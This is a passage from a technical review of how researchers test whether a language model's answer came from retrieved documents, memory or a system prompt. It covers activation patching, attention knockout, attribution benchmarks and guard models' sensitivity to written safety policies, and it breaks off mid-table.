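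The conclusion about the answer's representation needs some care because patching detects only differences between runs. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, the states at that word may not differ much. If they do differ because the model read the answer in one run and recalled it in the other, the result suggests that this difference has little effect on citing. Signals for the citation do gather at the answer's last token in the late layers, but they have to, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

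Van Dort and Heuss tested the components they had found by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant. Multiplying by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missed citations with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying by 0.6, with a stricter selection of components, removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents (69%). The 95% confidence interval for this rate is wide, from about 39% to 91%, because there were so few cases.

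They also tried the components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several documents and requires the model to combine them. The share of responses that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore affect citing outside the original prompts, but they fall far short of fully explaining it there. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. That is hard to explain if the components only control citations, so some of them may also help the model take answers from documents.

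These edits are good evidence about what makes this model cite sources. They don't show where its answers come from, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace the components that produce them.

### Blocking the route from a passage to the answer

Attention knockout tests the route itself. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to study how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". To stop token *i* from attending to token *j*, the program sets

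score(i, j) = −∞

in every head of the chosen layers. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the attention weight is zero and nothing from token *j*'s value vector reaches token *i* directly. In two models, blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

Unlike an attention map, knockout measures whether the answer changes without the attention, which is much closer to the question of use.

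The result depends on which links the program cuts. Cutting links in only one layer may have little effect because the information can cross in the next, so Geva and colleagues cut them across windows of five or nine layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) also cuts links in several layers at once for the same reason. Information can also travel through other tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models distracted by irrelevant images, therefore cuts the links from the images either to all the text after them or only to the last token of the prompt. If only the wider cut changes an answer, the information must have gone through tokens in between.

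The effect of blocking information also depends on when it is blocked. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, separates blocking while the model reads its prompt from blocking while it generates output. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) hid a key sentence at one stage or the other and found that retrieval generally required the sentence to be visible during generation. The model could get the rest of what it needed from the surrounding text at either stage.

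Blocking all later tokens from attending to a passage in every layer has nearly the same effect as deleting the passage. Like deletion, this test can miss that the model used the passage if the model also remembers the answer.

Even a large effect can mislead, because attention to a document can also bring in facts the model learned in training. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) gave models a false statement and blocked attention to different parts of it. When a model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false answer made the remembered answer more probable. Blocking attention to the name of the statement's subject made it less probable, which suggests that the model was recalling the fact through the name. Geva and colleagues' results help explain this, because they found that by the upper layers, the hidden state at the end of a subject's name encodes many related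 facts. When they decoded it into its 50 most probable words, nearly half were associated with the subject.

The policy page probably includes the chain's name, and the hidden state of that name could contain a "30 days" learned in training. Blocking the whole page might therefore block both that number and the rule stated on the page, so an investigator should block the number and the name separately.

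### Do reading and recall use different parts of the model?

If a model used different components to copy from a document and to recall from memory, an investigator could check which ones produced an answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) encouraged this idea by identifying "in-context heads", which favor an answer given in the prompt, and "memory heads", which favor a remembered one. Scaling the heads' outputs could switch some of the model's answers.

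Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, extended the idea to retrieved documents and built a detector for unsupported answers. It combines two scores:

- The context score takes the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most, averages their final hidden states and measures how similar the result is to the hidden state of the token being generated.
- The memory score decodes the hidden state into word probabilities before and after a feed-forward block and measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

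In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores for supported answers than for unsupported ones. Late feed-forward blocks had higher memory scores when the answer was unsupported. The heads whose scores best tracked support tended to be copying heads, which pass on the content of the tokens they attend to. Sun and colleagues then disturbed the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Each edit changed the probability of supported answers more than the same edit to other components.

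The detector adds up the memory scores and subtracts the context scores, with weights fitted to the data. On the RAGTruth dataset, its AUC was 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models, compared with 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the best competing method on each.

However, neither score isolates a source. A feed-forward block can change the predicted word, and so raise the memory score, by processing information that attention has just brought from the document. The context score could also be high when the model recalls "30 days" from memory while a head attends to the same words on the page. The AUC doesn't show how well the scores separate reading from recall either, because the labels, like those for Lookback Lens, record whether the output is supported.

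Li and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks contributed to answers that did depend on a document. They used ARC-JSD, their divergence score, to compare each component's output with and without the most important sentence. The most affected heads were mostly in the higher layers, and the most affected feed-forward blocks were in the middle and higher layers. In the mosquito example, the late feed-forward blocks made "two" more probable, so a late increase from these blocks is not by itself a sign of recall. Masking the ten most affected heads changed the response by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. This gap is modest given that the random figure varied by ±0.76.

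The strongest evidence for separate reading and recall routes comes from Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They looked for a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behavior, for each route. To find the reading circuit, they used contexts with a plausible false answer, such as the Space Needle being in New York, which the model copied. To find the recall circuit, they replaced the answer in the context with something meaningless, such as a dash, and the model answered "Seattle" instead. In each case they patched in states from a run about an unrelated subject and looked for the components where this most reduced the answer's probability.

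Disrupting copying almost completely took about ten heads, while disrupting recall took more than thirty. Feed-forward blocks played a larger part in recall. The two circuits shared few components. Basu and colleagues also switched the model from recall to reading for 92% of the questions by increasing attention to the context's answer, and for 68% by replacing the outputs of the main recall feed-forward blocks with their averages.

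Some of the separation may come from the prompts, since only one set contained a sensible answer to copy. Basu and colleagues also found that the attention head they used to locate answers in the context still attended strongly to the context's answer when the model answered from memory. Activity in such a head therefore does not prove that the model took its answer from the context.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that the same attention heads are used both to read the prompt and to recall facts learned in training. They disabled heads in Gemma-2b while it read false claims about capital cities. Disabling head 3 of layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 when the claim was one sentence long, but lowered it by 0.17 when a paragraph elaborated the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. Reading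 and recall may still use largely different parts of the model on a given kind of prompt, but a head's role on one kind of prompt can't be assumed to hold on another.

### When other components compensate

Disabling a component can change what the rest of the model does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the answer's logit, then replaced that output with one from another prompt. The logit often fell by less than the layer had contributed. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less.

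An edit that barely changes the answer is weak evidence that the component did nothing, because other components can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this compensation is usually incomplete, so removing a large contribution still causes a visible drop. In McGrath and colleagues' study, compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

A better remedy is to keep the other components from reacting. In path patching, an edit can affect only one chosen later component, and the rest of the model behaves as it did in the original run. Basu and colleagues held other components fixed in a similar way. Suppose head A has read "30" on the policy page, and head B would read it in the list of frequently asked questions if A failed. The table shows how much each adds to the logit of "30", relative to "14" as the only alternative:

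| Edit | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Total | Probability of "30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Disable A, let B react | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 96% |
| Disable A, hold B fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Disable B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 98% |

If we hold B fixed, the edit shows that the answer came through A and that B was an unused backup. The same reasoning applies in Halpern's example of the two rock throwers, where we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Removing text can't do this, because the model's other computations can change in response to the shorter context.

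In principle the method also works for memory. An investigator could hold the components that recall "30 days" at their original outputs and remove only what the page contributed. If the total fell, the page had contributed to the answer even though memory alone would have been enough. But this requires knowing which components carry information from which source. Basu and colleagues; Li, Chen and Tong; and *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* studied prompts in which the context contradicted memory or contained nonsense, so their results don't show that anyone can separate the sources when both give the same answer.

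### Unnatural states and short prompts

Editing a model's internal states may put it in a condition that ordinary text would never produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that setting a component to zero is especially likely to do this. The model may then fail because its later layers receive strange input, and the investigator could mistake that failure for dependence on the missing information. Heimersheim and Nanda note that copying a state from a real run with a closely matched document reduces this risk. Some risk remains because part of the model is then responding to one document and part to another. Holding components fixed creates similar mixtures. As with deleted text, a similar edit somewhere irrelevant can serve as a control, as when Li and colleagues masked random heads.

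Researchers also tend to find circuits using short prompts with a fixed form. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on prompts containing a false statement about a capital city. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of answers given from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The largest shift was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A circuit found with one wording could therefore describe behavior that almost disappears with another.

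The same circuit could still produce different behavior if its components contributed in different proportions. When Basu and colleagues disabled the reading circuit they had found on artificial prompts, accuracy on three standard question-answering datasets fell much more than when they disabled random components. At least part of that circuit therefore also matters for more realistic questions.

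The objection is most serious for a monitor that tracks a fixed list of attention heads across thousands of customer conversations. It matters less for one disputed answer, because the investigator can edit the run that produced it. The investigator would run the model again with the same question and system prompt but with "30" changed to "14" on the policy page, then copy internal states between the two runs. The result would apply only to that conversation and that change of number, but it would not depend on a circuit found elsewhere.

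## How do we know that an attribution method is right?

Leave-one-out attribution, which scores a passage by how far the answer's probability falls without it, performs well in some tests and poorly in others. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for it, while Abbas and colleagues report 0.54 to 0.67 on questions from the same dataset, ASQA. The two groups used different labels as ground truth, so the results don't conflict. Liu and colleagues labeled which documents contained an answer, while Abbas and colleagues labeled whether the answer came from the documents or from memory.

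Researchers get their ground truth by asking people to mark the evidence, by removing passages and measuring the effect, or by building cases in which they control where an answer can come from.

### Evidence that people have marked

In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), five people each marked the sentences that had most likely contributed to an AI agent's action. The sentences all five chose became the ground truth, and leave-one-out scored 0.81 to 1.00 on three measures of agreement with it. But people can only judge which sentences would justify the action to a reader, which is closer to support than to dependence.

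A model can base its answer on very different information than a reader would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a classifier to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The classifier still chose its original answer 64.0% of the time. Any annotator would mark the question as essential. An attribution method that gave the question a low score would usually be right about this classifier, but would be rated lower for disagreeing with the annotators.

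Labels that people made for another purpose may not measure whether a passage supports an answer. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, examined passages that search benchmarks list as relevant to a query. On three benchmarks, a language model judged that only 18.6%, 43.4% and 63.4% of these passages contained evidence for an answer. When they counted only the passages judged to contain evidence, the top-ranked search system changed on four of the five benchmarks they studied.

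On most of the benchmarks, discarding the same number of labels at random could have changed the systems' ranking about as much. The exception was TREC-COVID, where the discarded passages had supplied 47.5% of one system's score but 13.6% of another's. Wrong labels therefore distort a comparison most when they favor one method. Relevance labels probably favor attribution methods that respond to a passage's topic.

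### Grading removal with removal

Removing a passage measures dependence directly, but many attribution methods also work by removal. Ju and colleagues argue that such tests are circular. Evaluators typically alter the words that a method ranks highest and average the fall in the probability of the original prediction ŷ over N texts:

average fall = (1/N) × sum of [p(ŷ | text) − p(ŷ | altered text)].

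If each alteration deletes a single word, each term in the sum is that word's leave-one-out score, so the test measures how closely a method resembles leave-one-out.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three methods that score the words of movie reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces the other words with blank padding. Higher is better in each column:

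| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods did best on the test that altered the text the same way the method does, so an evaluator could make any of them look best by choosing the matching test.

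Other choices in a test's design can also change which method ranks best. For images, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that methods often rank very differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels are removed first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether a method's scores add up to the total change in the output. Methods designed to guarantee this, such as Shapley values, pass automatically. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the unusual inputs created by removal as the main drawback of common tests.

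Trinh and colleagues found signs of circularity in tests on retrieved documents. ContextCite had the highest LDS for all fifteen combinations of model and dataset, but it works by fitting a formula to the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random removals.

If a shop wants to know what its assistant will say after a page is deleted, deleting the page is the right test, and a method that predicts the result is right for that purpose. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to estimate every leave-one-out score with fewer runs of the model, so its estimates should be judged against the exact scores. Ju and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody should use removal tests to compare methods quantitatively.

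A removal test can also expose a poor approximation. AttriBoT is a fast approximation to leave-one-out, which always gets the best possible top-1 log-probability drop when computed exactly. Yet on HotpotQA with LLaMA3-8B, Trinh and colleagues measured a top-1 drop of 23.3 for AttriBoT and 41.7 for ContextCite. If both methods scored the same passages, AttriBoT often missed the most important one.

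The circularity matters when someone takes a good result as evidence that the method identified which of two copies the model read, because removing a copy can't show that.

### Building cases with a known source

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators or removals by controlling which sources contain the answer. Abbas and colleagues edit the dates in passages so that the original date can come only from the model's memory. This works only if the original date appears nowhere in the model's input. Their first version changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" when the text said 2029. Depending on the model, the original value was still visible in a title or the question for 31–95% of the answers they had labeled as coming from memory. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rate of answers from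 memory.

A human check of the labels revealed the mistake. After the correction, three annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels, and the majority agreed with the label in 82.8% of cases. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model repeated the altered date but said it was wrong. These answers were labelled "context", but the annotators chose "memory". Neither label is quite right, because the model used both the passage and its memory.

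Qwen2.5-14B produced such objections in about a quarter of all cases, while the smaller models rarely or never did. More capable models will probably detect such edits more often, which will make this kind of benchmark harder to build.

The size of the edit also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the edited date was 2 to 5 years from the original, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A benchmark with implausible edits therefore exaggerates how often a model relies on memory when the text is believable.

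A benchmark can still be useful even if some of its edits are faulty. When Zhou and colleagues excluded the faulty edits in *RAG-Stress*, the measured effect of strict instructions changed by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

### Why easy distractors favor the wrong methods

An attribution benchmark also needs passages that a method should rank low. Liu and colleagues showed how much the choice of these distractors matters:

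1. They took two documents that contained different correct answers to a question.
2. They added distractors until the context held between 3 and 24 documents. In one version the distractors came from searches for unrelated questions. In the other they came from a search for the same question but contained no correct answer.
3. They scored every document and calculated the AUC, here the chance that a document with an answer outscored a distractor.

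They compared leave-one-out with two scores that search engines use to match a document to a question. BM25 looks for shared keywords, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. With 24 documents and unrelated distractors, both search scores had AUCs close to 1.000, while leave-one-out had 0.829. With three documents and distractors on the same question, BM25 had 0.444 and cosine similarity 0.484, about the level of guessing. With distractors on the same question, leave-one-out had 0.876 for three documents and 0.824 for 24.

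The order reversed because the search scores don't depend on the model's answer. Suppose a customer asks about the refund deadline, and the context contains the shop's policy page and an article about penguins. Any score based on topic will rank the policy page first, whether or not the model used it. If we replace the article with a page on packing a refund parcel, both pages match the question and the search scores can't separate them. Leave-one-out still can, because removing the packing page hardly changes the probability of the model's answer, "30 days".

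A method that uses no information about the model can therefore get a nearly perfect score when all the distractors are unrelated to the question. This is a good reason to use distractors on the same question. Liu and colleagues also call causal methods "uniquely equipped" to identify what a model used, but their data does not establish this.

One problem is that their labels record whether a document contains a correct answer, which they checked by matching strings. The model may have ignored the document and answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value without any documents for 220 of 425 claims on ASQA. So when leave-one-out gives a low score to a document that contains a correct answer, we can't tell whether the method failed or the model didn't need the document.

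BM25 and question similarity are also weak baselines, since nobody designed them to detect what a model used. A comparison with ContextCite is more informative. Liu and colleagues used contexts in which several documents contained the same answer, and measured the share of the intended answers that appeared in the top-ranked documents. This avoids penalizing a method for choosing a different copy. Leave-one-out covered 79.2% of the answers, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. That is only about 40% of the possible improvement over random. ContextCite also beat the random ranking, by 10.5 points, while BM25 scored 1.4 points below random, a difference that was not statistically significant.

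Replacing each document with neutral text of the same length, instead of deleting it, gained 13.4 points. This is similar to the gain from deletion, which suggests that little of the effect came from deletion shifting the other documents' positions.

In another comparison, a language model judged which documents supported a set of responses. Embedding similarity matched its 858 judgments about as well as leave-one-out did overall, but leave-one-out was better at finding the main source. Liu and colleagues also built a system that chooses new documents based on which ones the model has already used. Using leave-one-out scores to identify those documents raised the share of correct answers the system found by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with assuming that the model had used every document. Similarity scores brought no improvement.

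### Answers that change and contexts that grow

Liu and colleagues also measured how often leave-one-out flags a document that contains no answer. They set a cut-off that only 5% of unrelated distractors exceeded, then applied it to distractors on the same question. When the model wrote a new answer for each context, up to 37% of these exceeded the cut-off. When they scored the same fixed answer in every context, the rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

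Some of the 37% may not be errors. A page about damaged goods doesn't contain the refund deadline, but it could lead the model to write "30 days, unless the item arrived damaged". In that case the page affected the answer, and its high score is correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and count only the results with a fixed answer as false-positive rates. They also found that models write longer and more cautious answers when given more documents, which changes the average score per token.

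Fixing the answer makes the test cleaner but less realistic. When a customer disputes an answer, the model has written it freely from everything in its context. An auditor can't infer from the low error rate for fixed answers how often the method would wrongly flag a document in such a case.

The number of documents also changes what a score means. Liu and colleagues convert each document's score into a share of the total and count the document as used if its share exceeds a cut-off. The proportion of documents that count as used falls as the number of documents *k* grows:

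proportion used ∝ k^(−0.68).

Increasing the number of documents from 2 to 24 would divide the proportion by about 5.4. Liu and colleagues interpret this dilution as a basic limit on how models use long contexts.

A simpler explanation is that the number of documents a model needs grows more slowly than the number in its context. A model that needs exactly two documents uses 100% of the documents in a context that contains only those two, and 8% in a context of 24. The exponent would be −1, a steeper fall than Liu and colleagues measured, even though the model reads perfectly. In contexts with little repetition, they found that the proportion fell from 57.5% of 2 documents to 16.4% of 24, so the number used rose from about 1.2 to 3.9. The shares also have to add up to 1, so the average share falls as documents are added, whatever the model does.

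Dilution still affects where to set a cut-off. For freely written answers, Liu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.555 × k^(−0.633) for k documents, which is about 0.28 for three documents and 0.07 for 24. An auditor who applied the three-document cut-off to a context of 24 documents would miss many that Liu and colleagues' method counts as used.

An investigator could use a control from *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) to find out whether a longer context or similar documents cause the change. The control compares a useful passage among 19 closely matching distractors with the same passage among distractors from much lower in the search results. Both sets have the same number of passages, so that number can't explain a difference in the results.

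### Teaching a model the facts first

To control what models had in memory, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. When the models answered test questions without any documents in the context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages. Three passages, labeled "in-weight", come from the collection used for fine-tuning. The other three, labeled "in-context", come from a collection that Trinh and colleagues left out of the fine-tuning. For each question, GPT-4o chose the three most relevant passages from ten candidates of each kind, then joined the six into one continuous document without dropping any facts.

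Trinh and colleagues use four metrics. In the formulas below, A is the model's accuracy with all six passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones, or with all the others:

- The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) is √(sufficiency × necessity), measured on the original model. Sufficiency is (A_top − A_none) / (A_all − A_none), and necessity is (A_all − A_others) / (A_all − A_none).
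- *Cross-model attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It is ½o₁ + ¼o₂ + ⅛o₃ + …, where o_d is the share of the top *d* passages that the two rankings have in common.
- The *attribution preservation score* (APS) combines the two as 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC).
- *Source separation precision* (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly identifies as in-weight or in-context. It covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without documents and the original model does not.

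For example, TracLLM's top three passages on Qwen3-8B had a sufficiency of 0.86 and a necessity of 0.49, which gives a BCS of 0.65. Its CAC was 0.34, so its APS was 0.45. TracLLM searches for important passages by repeatedly splitting the context in half. TokenShapley, the fourth method in the comparison, calculates Shapley values from the similarity of hidden states. The ranges below cover the three models, with the top three passages selected:

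| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38–0.56 | 0.39–0.56 | 0.43–0.48 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13–0.53 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.20–0.47 |
| AttriBoT | 0.42–0.43 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53–0.66 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.43–0.47 |

Two random rankings of six passages would have a CAC of about 0.33 on average, which makes the low CAC values more striking. After fine-tuning, TracLLM's ranking was hardly closer to its earlier one than a random ranking would have been.

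The BCS avoids judging methods by changes in probability, but it still works by removing passages. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine settings. TracLLM's score combines how much a passage contributes alone with how much its removal hurts, the same two things the BCS measures. Its success may therefore partly reflect the circularity that Trinh and colleagues criticize in other metrics. The results for LLaMA3-8B also look imprecise. Allowing for rounding, every sufficiency and necessity value for three of the four methods is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests a very small sample or coarse rounding.

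On source separation, every method scored close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B. The methods produce scores, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules to convert the scores into source labels. For AttriBoT, a passage counts as in-context if it has at least an equal share of the total score, which here is one sixth. These rules don't explain the failure, because the AUCs, which don't depend on a particular cut-off, were also near 0.5.

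But a perfect measure of dependence could fail this test too. The test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without documents, so the model may not need any of the six passages. If removing a passage never lowers the answer's probability, AttriBoT's rule labels every passage as in-weight and gets exactly half of them right. The correct labels are based on which collection each passage came from, but the model could have read a familiar passage or ignored a new one.

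Trinh and colleagues also say the questions and answers came from the fine-tuning data. If so, the models may have memorized the answers without learning them from the passages. The result is good evidence that these scores can't show whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, but much weaker evidence about whether the scores can identify the source of an answer.

### Is a low score for a familiar passage an error?

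Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports a correct answer to keep its high score even if the model already knows the fact. Their experiment can also be read as a success for removal-based methods. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downward, as they should if the models needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, which makes it more robust by their standard, but it did not detect a real change in how much the models depended on the passages.

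The right standard depends on how someone will use the score. For example, a system that hides low-scoring passages from users could hide the evidence they need to check an answer.

A low score also doesn't mean that changing the passage would have no effect. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims it could produce from memory.

The same experiment shows why it is hard to separate a model's knowledge from its use of documents. On Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues' best signal was the change at the disputed token when the documents are removed. Its AUC was 0.81 for claims the model couldn't produce without the documents, but only 0.65 for claims it could. They conclude that the signal measures what the model knew instead of what it used. ContextCite did no better than guessing on the same model, with an AUC of 0.51.

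Evaluators could make low scores easier to interpret by also reporting the answer's probability without any documents. If that probability is high, we should expect low scores for every passage. If the probability is low, such scores suggest that several passages contain the same fact.

### What a sound benchmark needs

To test whether a method measures dependence, a benchmark needs labels that describe what the model did rather than what the passages say. Its designers also have to know what the model can answer without the context, which is easier with invented facts. *DataDignity* (2026) contains 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles, which its designers taught to models through further training. It also includes reworded articles and distractors on similar topics, so that a method can't succeed by matching rare names. The benchmark tests whether methods can trace an answer to training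 data, but researchers could also put the same articles in the context, in the model's memory, or in both.

The distractors should concern the same question, and someone should check that they don't contain the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) includes such an audit. Of 100 distractors paired with queries, none was relevant and 91 were clearly irrelevant.

Benchmark designers also need to find every copy of a fact, and searching for the same words isn't enough. When Yuan and colleagues searched documents for key phrases, only 38.6% of the blocks they found contained a real copy. Having a model verify each block raised that share to 76.1%.

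Existing benchmarks meet different requirements:

| Test cases | What the label records | Model's memory checked | Distractors on the same question | Copies accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, by Brink and colleagues | the only likely source | yes | no | yes, for answers from memory |
| Date edits, by Abbas and colleagues | which value the answer follows | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixed contexts, by Liu and colleagues | which documents contain an answer | no | yes | yes, in one test |
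| WMDP-Cyber++, by Trinh and colleagues | which collection a passage came from | yes | no, all six passages are meant to be relevant | no |
| Long documents, by Yuan and colleagues | where the evidence is | no | yes, the rest of the document | yes |

The date edits come closest to meeting all the requirements, but they put the documents in conflict with the model's memory. None of these benchmarks shows which source a model used when the two agree.

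A simple artificial network could fill that gap. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings, where the designers know which inputs the network uses because they built it. Someone could build a small network with one route that copies a fact from the context, another that recalls it, and a switch between them. A good method's attribution should change when the switch changes, even if the answer stays the same. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real networks, so passing such a test would not show that a method works on a large language model. But a method that failed it would be hard to trust in a real dispute about where "30 days" came from.

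## Can internal signals show that a system prompt or safety policy shaped the answer?

An investigator tracing the source of "30 days" has a specific phrase to examine, but an instruction rarely produces one. A system prompt that tells the shop's assistant to be polite may slightly change every sentence of an answer. One that tells it never to discuss competitors may affect only what the assistant leaves out. Many instructions also repeat what the developer has already trained the model to do, so the answer would look the same without them.

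### Scoring answers the model did not give

An investigator can still measure a diffuse effect by summing it over the whole answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) does this for rules, using the same calculation as the log-probability drop for a passage. It takes the log-probability of a fixed response with the rule in place and subtracts the log-probability of the same response with the rule changed.

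An auditor can measure what a rule prevents by scoring a made-up response that the model didn't write. Suppose a model refuses to explain explosives with probability 0.99 without a rule against it and 0.9999 with the rule, and otherwise gives a dangerous answer. The rule raises the log probability of the refusal by only 0.01 but lowers that of the dangerous answer by 4.6, because it makes that answer a hundred times less likely. Over a million such requests, the rule would prevent about 9,900 dangerous answers. An auditor who scored only the refusal would conclude that the rule did nothing. In practice, a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, so the auditor would have to score several versions.

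An instruction can change a model's answers even if the model would have complied without it. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took successful answers, found a constraint that each one already met, and added that constraint to the prompt. Performance on mathematics, programming and multi-step questions fell substantially, even for advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

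### Removing, swapping and rewording a policy

The best evidence on written policies comes from guard models, which judge whether a conversation breaks a rule in a policy they are given. Each verdict is a single word, so researchers can change the policy and count how many verdicts change.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested three guard models with the full policy, no policy, and the policy minus only the violated rule. Deleting that rule makes "safe" the right verdict.

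| Model | F1 with the full policy | F1 with no policy | Verdict becomes "safe" without the violated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 55.1% | below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | below 6% | 36% |

Developers trained DynaGuard specifically to apply custom policies, and its F1 score fell sharply without one. But in 64% of cases its verdict did not change to "safe" when the violated rule was deleted, so the drop in F1 alone does not show that it reads the rules closely. Another rule in the list may have covered the same conduct, or the model may have relied on what it learned in training about harmful content. The 64% of cases in which Qwen3-4B did say "safe" after the deletion may overstate how closely it followed the rule, since they may include cases where it had missed the violation in the first place.

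Changing the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order doesn't change what the policy means. Deleting a rule also moves the rules after it, so an auditor should shuffle the list as a control before attributing a changed verdict to the deleted rule.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four small commercial models judge the same records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and a lenient one. For example, the strict policy might count "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Swapping the policies changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, which is strong evidence that the verdicts depended on what the policy said.

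They also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three people checked, and calculated

excess flips = P(verdict changes after rewording) − P(verdict changes when the same prompt is rerun).

The excess was as high as 9.1%. Moving exceptions into a separate section at the start had the largest effect on three of the four models. Even the smallest effect of a real change was more than three times as large as 9.1%, so the figures only weakly support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips. Still, a background rate of several percent matters to someone who edits one clause and sees one disputed verdict change. Trying several wordings of each version would help.

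A model can also follow a rule change in one output but not in another. Jev-Guard, a guard model with 2 billion parameters, computes a compliance output ("compliant" or "violation") and a safety output ("safe" or "unsafe") from its final hidden state. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited single rules without retraining the model, for instance by cutting the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. In 30 cases where an edit changed the right answer, the compliance output was right under both versions of the rule in 21, and the safety output in all 30. But in 30 control cases where the edit should have made no difference, the safety output was wrong six times. For example, it called keeping data for 14 days unsafe, although both limits allow it. Its perfect score in the first 30 cases may therefore come partly from a tendency to say "unsafe".

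Scoring cases in pairs helps detect a model that ignores its policy. If the right verdict differs between two versions of a policy, such a model gets half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores verdicts on images this way. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also includes examples that change the policy and keep the behavior fixed, but it reports accuracy on single verdicts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which received each policy but kept its own fixed list of harms, scored 58.9%, compared with 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 89.5% for a model that Feng and colleagues trained on similar examples. On another set of custom policies, Qwen3Guard-8B caught only 2% of the violations, so a policy in the context can apparently have almost no effect.

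The same changes can test an assistant that has to obey a policy itself:

| Change to the policy | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
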